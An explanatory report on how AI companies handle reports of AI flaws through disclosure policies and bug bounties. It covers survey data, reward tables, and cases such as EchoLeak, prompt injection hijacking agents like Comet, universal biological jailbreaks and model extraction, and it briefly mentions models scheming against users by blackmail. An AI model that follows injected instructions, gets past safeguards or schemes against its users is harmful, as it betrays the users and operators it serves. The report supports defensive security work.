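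### A leaked mailbox, a dangerous answer and an invented fact

EchoLeak is the easiest case for people who judge a flaw only by its outcome. Private data could leave the company, so they would have Microsoft accept the report and fix the fault. Google applies the same reasoning in its October 2025 rules. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the rules exclude prompt injections as such but cover leaks of sensitive information without the user's approval, which a prompt injection can cause. Rules written for AI become useful later, when the company has to decide how reliably the attack must work and whether the fix should stop one email or every email of that kind.

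Judging by the outcome gives a less clear answer for a jailbreak that yields dangerous biological detail. The harm could be far worse than a stolen mailbox. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. According to ARI's summary, these protections apply to models that might significantly help people with basic technical knowledge create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Yet a policy that covers only security properties would reject a report of such a jailbreak.

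A definition of a flaw can stay focused on outcomes and count more of them. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw this way, including behaviour that violates a policy on safety or "other undesirable effects". But someone then has to write down which answers the model must not give and how much detail makes an answer dangerous. Those rules amount to a new policy, so defining flaws by outcomes is closer to defining them by policy than it first seems.

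OpenAI said in its earlier bounty rules that jailbreaks are not discrete bugs and that addressing them "often involves substantial research and a broader approach". Its newer safety bounty keeps part of this reasoning. A flaw outside the listed categories may earn a reward if it has a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

Google objected more broadly. After the first year of its AI reward programme, it said that a model may have an infinite number of possible jailbreaks, so fully preventing them "may be completely infeasible". In 2025 it still held that a reward programme was not "the right format" for problems with content. It asked users to report these problems inside the product, with details of the model and the context, which could make a fault easier to reproduce.

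Other companies seem less troubled by the lack of a fix. Piao and colleagues collected vendors' reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven called the behaviour expected, and only two said they couldn't patch the flaw.

Being hard to repair does not make a flaw less serious. Piao and colleagues remark that OpenAI's and Google's statements suggest the companies are selling products they admit they can never fix, or at least not directly. They doubt, however, that this is new. Ordinary computers are also too complex to be perfectly secure, and the software industry has long released products first and repaired them later. A company that pays for a report of a browser bug doesn't expect it to be the last. Similarly, a jailbreak report can help a developer block an easy attack or learn how much effort an attack takes, even if other attacks remain.

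OpenAI has since weakened its own objection. NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* reports that in July 2026 the company made a trial bounty for biological jailbreaks permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The top reward is for a universal jailbreak, with smaller sums for lesser but useful findings. OpenAI made the problem manageable by limiting it to one subject, admitting only approved researchers and defining in advance what counts as full success.

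This approach largely answers Google's concern about impact, since any jailbreak that reliably defeats the biological safeguards is serious. It doesn't settle which reports are duplicates or guarantee that OpenAI can fix what researchers find. The companies have good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but those reasons don't justify ignoring the most dangerous jailbreaks. The Effective Altruism Forum post similarly argues that OpenAI and Google should accept reports of jailbreaks, at least when the jailbreaks produce dangerous information.

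A hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact, is the weakest candidate for a bounty. If a bookshop's chatbot recommends a novel that doesn't exist, no attacker is involved, no security property fails and the answer contains nothing forbidden. In its policy, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, Amazon describes such problems as having "no clear application security impact".

The harm can still be real, for example when someone relies on an invented medical fact, but paying for individual reports is a poor way to reduce it. People can find new hallucinations every day, and a developer learns very little from one more wrong date. It learns more by asking the model thousands of questions with known answers and measuring how often the model is wrong. This could change as models improve. The Effective Altruism Forum post proposes rewards for reporting hallucinations once they are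 so rare that companies' own tests no longer find new ones. A report would then give the company information it could not easily get itself.

Hallucinations also lead researchers to report flaws that don't exist. A researcher may believe that a model has revealed a secret password when the model has made it up, a problem that rarely arises with conventional software. Under OpenAI's earlier rules, such reports earned nothing, and neither did getting the model to pretend to be a computer running code. Researchers who thought they had run code outside OpenAI's isolated area for it had to send output showing where the code had run.

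## What 264 AI companies' disclosure policies say

A researcher who finds a jailbreak or prompt injection has to work out from the company's published rules whether it will accept a report. Piao and colleagues conducted the widest survey of those rules, covering 264 companies. They first released it in September 2025 as *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, revised it in January 2026 under its present title, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, and presented it at that year's USENIX Security Symposium.

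### How the survey worked

Piao and colleagues chose companies from nine lists of AI products that the market research firm Gartner keeps for business buyers, ranging from generative models and code assistants to data-science platforms. They used these lists rather than rely on companies' own descriptions, because many companies advertise AI that their products hardly use. After merging duplicates, they had 264 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Apple, DeepSeek and Huawei. They put each company in one category, so a company that sells both a model and a code assistant counts as a model provider.

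The researchers looked for each company's policy in security.txt files, on the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, and through ordinary web searches, then checked the company's own website. They found 168 policy documents. For the other 96 companies they found nothing, not even an email address for security reports. They may have missed a few, but they expect that a security researcher with a flaw to report would have had the same trouble.

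Only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The team took 422 passages about AI from these 48 policies and sorted them by topic. Two team members first sorted the same 100 passages independently and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The team also collected old versions of the 48 policies, mostly from the Internet Archive, to see when the rules on AI had changed.

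They then compared the policies with two other records. They used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI systems, to find 320 incidents involving companies whose policies mention AI. They also sorted 260 papers about attacks on AI that four security conferences published between 2020 and 2024.

### Companies with no way to report

Forty percent of the companies ran a bug bounty, the most common arrangement. Another 16% had an unpaid disclosure policy, and 21 companies (8%) gave only a contact address. The remaining 96 companies (36%) had no disclosure channel. About a quarter of them had a web page describing their security, and Piao and colleagues suggest that they may rely on their own researchers or hired testers.

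The 36% figure is less alarming because it mostly doesn't describe the companies behind well-known chatbots. Only 8% of model providers had no channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms. Attackers may find those platforms harder to reach than a chatbot open to anyone on the internet, and some of the companies may be start-ups without a security team. Even so, publishing an email address costs almost nothing, and the paper recommends that every company do at least that.

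Model providers were also the most likely to address AI flaws in their policies. About 48% did, compared with 18% of the whole sample. This may be because many of the other companies build on someone else's model and can't change it.

### Which AI flaws are in scope

Piao and colleagues counted 140 statements that put some kind of AI flaw in or out of scope, 94 in and 46 out. The table gives the counts for the main kinds. The percentages are calculated from the counts because the paper's text gives slightly different figures in places, such as 17% for hallucination in one version and 14% in another.

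| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data that the user should not see | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions that the user has no permission to take | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying or stealing a model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Damage to the integrity of the system | 5 | 1 | 83% |
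| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause a mistake) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Inference attacks (deducing private facts, such as what was in the training data) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Information disclosure through unexpected behaviour | 7 | 2 | 78% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Data leakage from the model | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
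| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Companies are most willing to accept a report when the flaw threatens somebody's data or the company's own property, and least willing when the only result is something the model wrote. Among the 140 statements, 91% of those about the security of the surrounding system put the flaw in scope, compared with 69% of those about attacks on the model itself and 50% of those about problems with its features, such as harmful output. The near-unanimity on accepting reports of model extraction fits this pattern. Google explains that its models often contain "sensitive intellectual property", so the company is harmed when somebody steals one.

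At most eleven companies took any position on jailbreaks, so if one more of them had accepted jailbreak reports, the share would have risen from 27% to 36%. More than 250 others didn't say whether they would accept such reports. The figures therefore describe only the few companies that addressed the question, and they don't show how likely an AI company picked at random would be to accept a jailbreak report.

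Sorting every statement into "in" or "out" also leaves out some conditions. Several companies generally exclude a kind of flaw but make exceptions when the researcher can demonstrate real harm or reproduce the result reliably. The travel company Priceline, for example, reviews AI flaws case by case and pays for those that someone could exploit "in a meaningful way". Five companies gave poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding a flaw, the same problem that OpenAI's 50% threshold addresses.

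### Legal protection and pay

Safe harbours appear in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of the others, or about 54 documents in total. Roughly a third of the companies with a policy or contact page, and a fifth of all 264, offer one. Many unpaid disclosure policies seem to contain no explicit promise to protect researchers from prosecution, although Piao and colleagues, who did the count, remark that such policies at least give some protection.

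Policies that mention AI are more complete in almost every respect. For example, 88% define which products are in scope, against 49% of the others, and 65% commit the company to a response time, against 31%. A company with a large security team probably writes a longer policy, and a longer policy is more likely to cover both AI and legal protection, so a link between the two doesn't show that attention to AI makes a company treat researchers better. Nearly 40% of the companies had fewer than six of the 15 elements that the team looked for, such as a scope, a reward scale or a submission guide. Three quarters of the ordinary policies that set legal conditions named no particular law and told researchers only to obey applicable laws.

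Only 33 bounties have published rates for AI flaws, about one for every eight companies in the sample. Twenty of them use the same scale as for conventional vulnerabilities. Four pay less for AI flaws, and nine pay more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, often because the company counts its AI products among its core assets. None of those nine pays more for an AI flaw than its top reward for a conventional one. Companies that pay for AI flaws therefore seem to treat them about as seriously as other flaws, although rewards in private programmes are unknown.

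### Proactive, silent and restrictive companies

Piao and colleagues divide the 264 companies into three profiles, which contain rather different kinds of company:

| Profile | Companies | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 9 that encourage reports about AI and explain what they want; 29 that list AI products or flaws within their ordinary rules; 8 that send such reports to a separate, unpaid channel |
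| Silent | 115 | 66 with their own policy and 49 on a bounty platform, none of which has updated its policy to address AI |
| Restrictive | 103 | 96 with no reporting channel; 7 that refuse reports about AI |

The nine most supportive companies are Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Mozilla, Atlassian, Priceline and Skyscanner. Five of them publish guides to testing their AI products, and four have separate severity ratings for AI flaws. Two already had rules about researchers' own use of AI, such as requiring them to disclose that AI helped write the report. Most of the 29 companies in the next group, which includes Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, do little more than list the AI products that are in scope, so researchers often can't tell how the company will judge a flaw.

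"Proactive" is generous for the eight companies with a separate, unpaid channel, because some of them say in the same policy that problems with a model are not valid vulnerabilities. Of the 103 companies labelled "restrictive", 96 have no channel for reports of any kind. The label is too harsh for them, since it implies a decision to keep AI reports out. Only the other seven, less than 3% of the sample, explicitly refuse reports about AI, and one of them, the Brazilian bank Nubank, calls its exclusion temporary.

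Policies that don't mention AI flaws are the hardest to interpret, because the company may still accept reports of them under its general rules, as Cursor's developers did, or through the AI categories on a bounty platform's form.

One set of counts is also inconsistent. The 46 proactive companies and the seven that refuse AI reports make 53 with a stated position, yet only 48 companies reportedly mention AI. The discrepancy is too small to change the general picture, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact size of any subgroup.

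### How the rules changed

The archived policies contain 205 AI-related changes at 46 companies. The earliest dates from December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor declared its AI product out of scope. Piao and colleagues report that the software company Asana began accepting reports of prompt injection in 2020. That date may be wrong, because the paper gives March in one place and June in another, and both are more than two years before ChatGPT made prompt injection widely known.

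Few other companies changed their rules before 2023. Seven did in 2023, at least twenty in 2024 and more than fifteen in 2025 up to August. Over half of the changes concerned what is in or out of scope. Companies usually settled scope first and rewards and definitions later. Microsoft revised its rules most often.

Companies wrote rules about some attacks long after researchers had described them. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company in the sample stated that it would accept reports of one until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay may have been shorter than seven years, because a company might have accepted such a report earlier under its general rules. The delay was much shorter for jailbreaks and prompt injection, which became popular topics on social media only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

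Disclosure policies change quickly, so a survey of them soon goes out of date. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI was one of the eight companies with a separate, unpaid channel, but it has since opened its safety bounty.

### Incidents that few companies take reports of

The problems that companies' policies cover often differ from those in public reports of harm. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents, and misinformation another 15%. Piao and colleagues group these as content safety (41% of incidents) and note that only about 5% of vendors accept reports of such problems. Model theft and adversarial examples accounted for less than 10%, though several large companies cover them at length in their rules.

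The mismatch is real but smaller than it looks from those two figures, because the incidents all involve companies that mention AI in their policies, while the 5% is a share of all 264. That 5% is about 13 companies, or 27% of the 48 that mention AI.

Incident counts are also a poor measure of harm. The database depends on press reports and public submissions. People notice false stories because they are meant to attract attention, but a company can fix a security hole without outsiders hearing of it. Meta and Twitter each led a category of incidents, so some cases probably concern social networks rather than models that users can jailbreak. Piao and colleagues call this comparison less precise than their other results.

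The paper attributes the exclusions partly to a belief that misuse comes with the product, and its later title quotes Google to that effect. But in Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, the quoted phrase explains why the company runs a separate programme for abuse. Google distinguishes a vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an abuse risk, where the company often should keep the feature and add protections against misuse "at scale". The programme accepts reports of any abuse risk in the services that Google's main bounty covers. Google gives other reasons for refusing to pay for jailbreaks.

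Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least keep track of toxic or false content, through a dedicated reporting form and by monitoring how people use their products, and let outside researchers study the data. They don't ask companies to pay for every report of such content. Tracking seems a better remedy than payment for most of the 41%, because a company might learn a lot from a rising number of complaints about the same subject.

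### What the survey could not see

The survey covers only what companies publish. It could not examine the rules of private bounties, and it does not cover in-house testing, outside testers under contract or safeguards built into products. Piao and colleagues also had no data on how many reports each company received, accepted or fixed. Whether a company has a reporting channel, and how good its policy is, may therefore not reflect how much it tests its products or how promptly it reads reports. Piao and colleagues say that their findings do not reflect the full extent of companies' security practices.

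Gartner's lists favour established companies, so the results probably look better than they would for the industry as a whole. A preliminary look at smaller companies that add ready-made AI to their products suggested that they have not yet begun to address AI flaws in their policies.

### What the developers of AI agents publish

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked at both disclosure policies and other safety work for 30 AI agents on the market at the end of 2025. Comparing the two for the same products helps show how much a disclosure policy reveals about a company's other safety work. They chose the 30 from 95 candidates. Each had to be publicly available, suitable for general tasks and able to do most of its work without help. Each also had to attract wide public interest or come from a major developer. Twelve are chat applications such as ChatGPT,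 five are browsers or similar programs that operate a computer for the user, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build agents.

Seven researchers used public sources to fill in 45 fields for each of 30 agents, then gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. Developers sent substantive comments on only four agents. Eight fields concern safety, including safeguards, test results, testing by outsiders and known incidents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries.

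Eighteen of the 30 agents (60%) have a bug bounty or a disclosure policy. This is close to the 56% of companies in Piao and colleagues' sample that have either, but the Index counts products, and large companies have several. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all run such programmes, make ten of the 30 agents. If all ten are among the 18, only eight of the other 20 agents have a bounty or policy.

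Of the eight safety fields, the researchers could fill the one for bug bounties and disclosure policies most often. A chart in the conference version of the *2025 AI Agent Index* shows that they found no information about a bounty or policy for eight agents, compared with 22 for outside testing. Another four agents are in neither that group of eight nor the 18 with a bounty or policy, perhaps because the researchers confirmed that they have neither. The developers of 25 agents disclose no results from their own safety tests, and those 25 must include at least 13 of the 18 agents with a bounty or policy.

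The field also records very little. The sample entry for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, contains only the word "Yes" and a link to a reporting form. A bounty that covers a company's website but excludes everything its agent does could also be recorded as "Yes". Some of the 18 programmes may well be of that kind, since only 18% of the companies in the larger survey mention AI flaws.

Developers publish little more safety evidence for the most autonomous agents than for others. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 agents have "frontier levels of autonomy", but developers have published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other developers often rely on tests of the underlying model. Lead author Leon Staufer said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack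 basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026) that many "tick the AI safety box by focusing on the large language model underneath".

Testing a model alone can miss faults that arise when an application gives it tools and access to private data, as EchoLeak did. Another example is Perplexity's browser agent Comet, which carries a task through to the end with little chance for the user to step in. In 2025 outside researchers found several prompt injections in Comet, including one that let hostile text on a web page make it carry out commands. Perplexity has published research on defending against prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself and no testing by outsiders that Perplexity had made public.

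Like the survey of policies, the Index can't show what developers do in private, so it separates "None found" from a confirmed "None". Staufer and colleagues still see a weak form of "safety-washing" overall, because developers publish general safety principles but leave out most of the test results that would let an outsider check them. Of the 30 agents, 15 come from developers that refer to some kind of safety framework, and five come from developers that publish their own test results.

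## What the largest AI developers accept and pay for

Whether a company pays for a flaw depends on the programme's rules, which can differ a good deal even within one company. OpenAI runs three separate bounties, for security, safety and biological jailbreaks. The biological jailbreak bounty is private, and in July OpenAI changed it from a temporary contest to an ongoing programme (OpenAI, 2026).

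The table compares these three with Google's bounty for its AI products and Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks. It takes the terms for Google and Anthropic from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, the Effective Altruism Forum's June 2026 critique.

| Programme | Pays for | Excludes | Top reward | Who may take part | Terms as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex, the API Platform and other services | Content of prompts and answers without a further security impact (earlier rules) | $100,000, or $171,925 with bonuses | Anyone | November 2026 |
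| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, abuse of accounts | Jailbreaks | $7,500 | Anyone | March 2026 |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a fixed biosafety test | Jailbreaks on other subjects | $50,000 | Approved researchers | July 2026 |
| Google, AI products | Harmful actions by AI products, leaks of users' data, theft of a model | Content that breaks Google's policies, hallucinations | $20,000 | Anyone | June 2026 |
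| Anthropic, model safety | New jailbreaks that get answers to a fixed set of harmful biological questions | Jailbreaks on other subjects | $35,000 | Approved or invited researchers who sign a confidentiality agreement | June 2026 |

### OpenAI's security bounty

Published maximums for OpenAI's security bounty range from $20,000 to about $172,000, mostly because old figures remain online. OpenAI raised the maximum from its original $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025 (ITPro, *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*), but an older copy of its rules on Bugcrowd still shows $20,000.

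OpenAI announced the latest rise in bug bounty rewards on 2 November 2026, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. It raised the base rewards for less exceptional flaws. A critical vulnerability in a core product can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and Help Net Security reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. The highest base reward is still $100,000, although KultureGeek's *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité* presents that figure as new.

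The $172,000 comes from three bonuses that multiply one another. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives a multiplier of 1.15 for a high-quality report and 1.30 for a flaw in a recently launched feature. The third bonus is for loyalty, and the published total implies that it is another 1.15 at the highest of the five tiers. The same multipliers explain OpenAI's other example, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account when the victim clicks once:

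| | One-click account takeover | Exceptional flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| With the bonus for report quality (× 1.15) | $34,500 | $115,000 |
| With the bonus for a recent feature (× 1.30) | $44,850 | $149,500 |
| With the highest loyalty bonus (× 1.15) | $51,577 | $171,925 |

The account takeover would previously have earned $6,500, so its reward is now almost eight times as large with every bonus and about 4.6 times as large with none. An excellent report about an older feature, from someone without a loyalty bonus, would earn $34,500. Both totals are illustrations, and Clubic notes that OpenAI has not paid anyone the $171,925.

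The bonus for recent features makes sense, since a bounty program tends to receive fewer reports as it ages. The loyalty bonus is harder to reconcile with Maillart and colleagues' conclusion that new researchers are worth more to a company than existing ones. But their data predate the surge in AI-written reports. A company that now spends much of its time rejecting invented bugs may be willing to pay extra to researchers whose reports it already trusts. OpenAI has not explicitly linked the new rewards to that problem.

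Google's experience in 2024 suggests that higher rewards will bring OpenAI a modest rise in reports overall and a larger one in exceptional reports. OpenAI raised its rewards by more than Google did, but Punto Informatico describes OpenAI's old rewards as rather low compared with those of competitors. It says that Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a vulnerability that exposed private chats, yet it also says that a flaw exposing users' messages could now earn $100,000. The two flaws may differ greatly in how easily an attacker could use them, but a researcher can't tell from the advertised maximum whether to expect a reward closer to $5,000 or $100,000.

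OpenAI is applying the new ranges to reports it had received but not yet paid for. It will also top up bounties it awarded in the 30 days before the announcement.

### Hacktron, Cathedral and the limits of scope

A break-in that outside researchers reported to OpenAI shows how much a bounty's scope affects the reward. Three researchers at the security firm Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to find a way into the internal infrastructure around OpenAI's code repositories. They gained control of a server through OpenAI's public discussion forum, then used a flaw in OpenAI's login system to take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of current employees. InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026) reports that this took less than three days and cost under $3,000 in model usage.

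OpenAI fixed the vulnerability within 14 hours and paid $6,500. The payment covered only the login flaw, because the forum runs on Discourse, another company's software, and was outside the bounty's scope. After paying for the model, the three researchers had at least $3,500 left to share. If OpenAI treated the login flaw like its example of a one-click takeover, the same report could now earn $30,000 to $51,577. Hacktron probably won't receive the difference, because InfoCity reported the payment in September and the top-up goes back only to early October.

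OpenAI has reasons to leave a supplier's software such as Discourse out of scope, since it can't rewrite that software and may not have the right to let strangers test it. But a flaw in the forum that exposes employees' accounts is just as dangerous when a supplier wrote the code, which is why CISA and its partners advise against arbitrary limits. Unlike OpenAI, Microsoft is extending its bounty to all its products and even to third-party code, according to a news item listed with ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*.

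In November 2026 OpenAI made a separate arrangement with Hacktron that covers part of this gap. Hacktron's chief executive, Zayne Zhang, explains in *Partnering with OpenAI* that its researchers will work with OpenAI's engineers and give priority to connections with third-party services. Zhang describes the target as complex vulnerabilities "at the boundaries between interconnected systems". The researchers also get broader access to OpenAI's most advanced models through a programme called Daybreak Red. In some respects this is a better way to test such connections than a public bounty, because the testers can ask the engineers how the systems fit together. It doesn't help other researchers who find a flaw in a supplier's software, unless OpenAI widens the scope of its public bounty.

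Along with the higher rewards, OpenAI announced another collaboration, with Cathedral Systems, a start-up whose founders include former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting body. Cathedral's researchers will join OpenAI's next internal security sprint, a short period in which staff concentrate on finding and fixing vulnerabilities. They will work alongside OpenAI's teams and use its models to test the company's defences.

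Like Hacktron, Cathedral had recently broken into a large AI developer through third-party software. KultureGeek reports that Cathedral reached commercial, personnel and IT systems at Anthropic while taking part in a bug-hunting programme. Anthropic said that users' conversations with Claude, its source code and its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were not compromised. Two cases are too few to show how common this route is, but they suggest that excluding suppliers' software from bug bounties is risky.

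OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a previous sprint in which more than 250 people used the company's latest models to find, validate and fix vulnerabilities across the company. It also describes OpenAI's plan to automate this work so that it runs continuously. Very little of this work appears in the rules of a bounty, so a company with modest rewards and a narrow public scope could be spending far more on its own searches, while one that advertises $172,000 could be doing little else.

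### OpenAI's safety bounty

Accounts differ on when OpenAI opened its safety bounty. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* gives July 2025, but OpenAI's announcement is dated 25 March 2026 and calls the programme new. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* also treats it as new, though it dates the announcement a day later. The later opening is consistent with Piao and colleagues' finding in August 2025 that OpenAI had only an unpaid channel for problems with its models.

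The public bounty therefore began in March 2026. The July date might refer to an earlier private phase or to one of OpenAI's invited biology contests. The Effective Altruism Forum post describes it as worrying that OpenAI had rewarded so few reports since July 2025, but the public bounty was then only about three months old.

Its scope has three parts. The largest covers agents, including the Atlas browser, Codex and the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services. OpenAI will pay for a prompt injection that hijacks another person's agent reliably enough to meet the 50% threshold. It also accepts reports of one of its agents doing something forbidden on OpenAI's own website at scale, or taking another action that could plausibly cause material harm. Researchers can test connections that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to outside tools, but they must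 obey the terms of the other companies involved.

The other two parts protect OpenAI's own information and systems. One covers model answers that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning, and other leaks of company secrets. The other covers ways around account controls, such as evading a ban, defeating measures against automated use or faking the signals OpenAI uses to decide whether an account is trustworthy.

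A report must also describe something OpenAI can fix. According to ITPro, the company told researchers that it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". The problem must be consistently reproducible, and any account used as the victim must be the researcher's own test account. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI decides the amount of each reward and pays up to $7,500 for reports of high-severity issues that include clear steps for fixing them. The minimum is $250.

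Someone who finds a flaw has to work out which OpenAI bounty covers it. If the flaw lets a person use features or see data beyond their permissions, the report should go to the security bounty. If planted text gets someone's agent to leak the same data, it should go to the safety bounty. The base reward could be $30,000 if a stranger can obtain a customer's private messages through a critical error in OpenAI's code, but the safety bounty offers at most $7,500 if the stranger can get the same messages by hijacking an agent.

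OpenAI can justify some difference in payment, because a hijack can be less reliable and harder to fix. The same staff sort the reports for both bounties and can move a report from one to the other, so the gap may be smaller in practice. The published rules don't make clear when a hijack is serious enough to earn the higher rate.

Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI may pay for some other flaws outside its listed categories. The Effective Altruism Forum post calls the standard for these vague. It proposes that companies publish examples of reports they accepted and rejected, with the reasons and the amounts paid, as far as they can without helping attackers. Such examples would be particularly useful here, since a researcher might spend weeks on a finding when payment depends entirely on how OpenAI reads one sentence.

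### Google's bounty for AI products

Google's rules classify attacks by what the attacker can achieve. The two most serious categories are leaks of a user's sensitive information and "rogue actions", in which an AI product does something that clearly harms security, for instance after a prompt injection. An attack might begin with a calendar invitation that causes the recipient's assistant to do something the recipient never asked for.

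Lower categories cover flaws that let an attacker show users a convincing phishing page without Google's usual warning about user-generated content, or block other people's access to an AI service. Google also pays for ways around access controls that expose only non-sensitive information. It may reward other security or abuse problems at its discretion.

The reward depends on the product as well as the harm. A flaw in Google Search earns more than an equivalent one in NotebookLM, a tool for asking questions about one's own documents. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, the maximum is $20,000, for the most serious kind of flaw in one of the most important products. This is about a fifth of the top reward Google set in 2024 for flaws in its most sensitive services, which was $101,010.

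Google doesn't pay for content that merely breaks its policies, such as an insult that Gemini writes for the person who jailbroke it. It may pay if the harmful content is part of an attack on someone else, for example when a flaw lets an attacker insert a convincing phishing message into another user's session.

Google's reward for model theft covers attacks that extract "complete, detailed, and confidential model parameters". A researcher who recovered only a small part of a model would apparently have to rely on Google's discretion. Extracting an entire model would earn at most $20,000 under these rules, although the model cost far more to build. Rewards depend partly on what researchers will work for, so they are a poor measure of how much the company values what a flaw puts at risk.

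### Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta

Anthropic runs one bounty for ordinary security flaws and another for jailbreaks. The jailbreak bounty tests the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that check users' prompts and the model's responses. Like OpenAI's biology bounty, it pays for universal jailbreaks and is open only to researchers the company has approved.

Researchers who disagree with Microsoft's rating of an AI flaw can cite the company's separate severity table for such flaws. Microsoft's wider scope for third-party code could also matter for AI products, because they often combine a model with tools and data from several suppliers.

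The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from advanced technology, noted in July 2026 that Meta had extended its bug bounty to catastrophic risks. OpenAI and Anthropic also have bounties that cover at least some of the most serious misuse of their models.

### Which harms earn a reward

The programmes open to anyone fit the pattern in Piao and colleagues' survey. They pay most readily for harm to accounts, data and the company's own property, and seldom for harm caused by what a model tells its user. One explanation is self-interest. A company loses customers if strangers can read their messages, and loses an advantage over competitors if someone copies its model, while a dangerous answer may harm people who have never used the product.

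Another explanation, given by both OpenAI and Google, is that jailbreaks can't be fixed the way ordinary bugs can. This can't be the whole reason, because both companies pay for reports of prompt injection, which also has no complete fix. OpenAI also pays for reports of a model revealing proprietary information about its reasoning, which is likewise a fault in the model's output and may require the same remedies as a jailbreak.

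The difficulty of judging a report may explain more. OpenAI's staff can quickly recognise their own company's secrets and can see whether a hijacked agent sent a message it shouldn't have. To judge a dangerous answer, they need to know whether it is correct and detailed enough to help, and whether the user could have found it elsewhere. A public bounty for all harmful answers would bring in many reports that need such expert judgement. The biology programmes avoid much of this work by setting fixed questions and admitting only approved entrants.

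Those programmes also show that companies will pay well for reports of harmful answers when they consider the harm serious enough. OpenAI's $50,000 reward for a universal biological jailbreak is more than the $30,000 base reward for an ordinary critical vulnerability in ChatGPT, and nearly seven times the maximum in its public safety bounty. Excluding jailbreaks from a public bounty is therefore not evidence that the company doesn't care about them.

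Some of the paid categories also protect people outside the company. OpenAI uses bans to stop people from misusing its models, so a flaw that lets banned users return can endanger the public as well as the company. Hijacked agents mainly harm customers and anyone whose information those customers hold.

The largest gap is in coverage of serious harms outside biology. For example, OpenAI's public safety bounty and Google's both exclude jailbreaks that get a model to help with a cyberattack, even if they work every time. The Effective Altruism Forum post argues that every developer should pay for evidence that a model gives substantial help with cyberattacks, and for reports of a model scheming against its users, for example by blackmailing them. A company could extend its biology programme to cyberattacks by writing another fixed set of tasks and choosing suitable testers. Scheming would be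 harder to cover, because the company would have to decide whether the model had really acted against the user or had only followed the researcher's prompting.

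## Paying people to jailbreak a model, and what the results measure

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay approved researchers for universal jailbreaks. When nobody finds one, the company can report how many skilled people tried and failed to break its safeguards. The strength of that evidence depends on who tried, how long they spent and what the company counted as a success.

### How an invited programme works

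OpenAI and Anthropic begin by choosing their testers from applicants. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience. For a contest on its model GPT-5.5, it wanted people with a background in AI testing, security or biosecurity, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive and sends invitations through HackerOne. Successful applicants at both companies sign a non-disclosure agreement, which may deter some capable researchers.

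Testers then receive a fixed set of questions that the model should refuse to answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contest had five, and Anthropic's published tests had eight or ten. To earn OpenAI's full prize, a tester had to defeat the safeguards on all five with one jailbreak. Anthropic gives its testers free access to a copy of its newest model with the same filters that protect the public version, on condition that they use it only for authorised testing. Anthropic also wants to learn whether its monitoring detects the attacks, so even a failed attempt can be useful.

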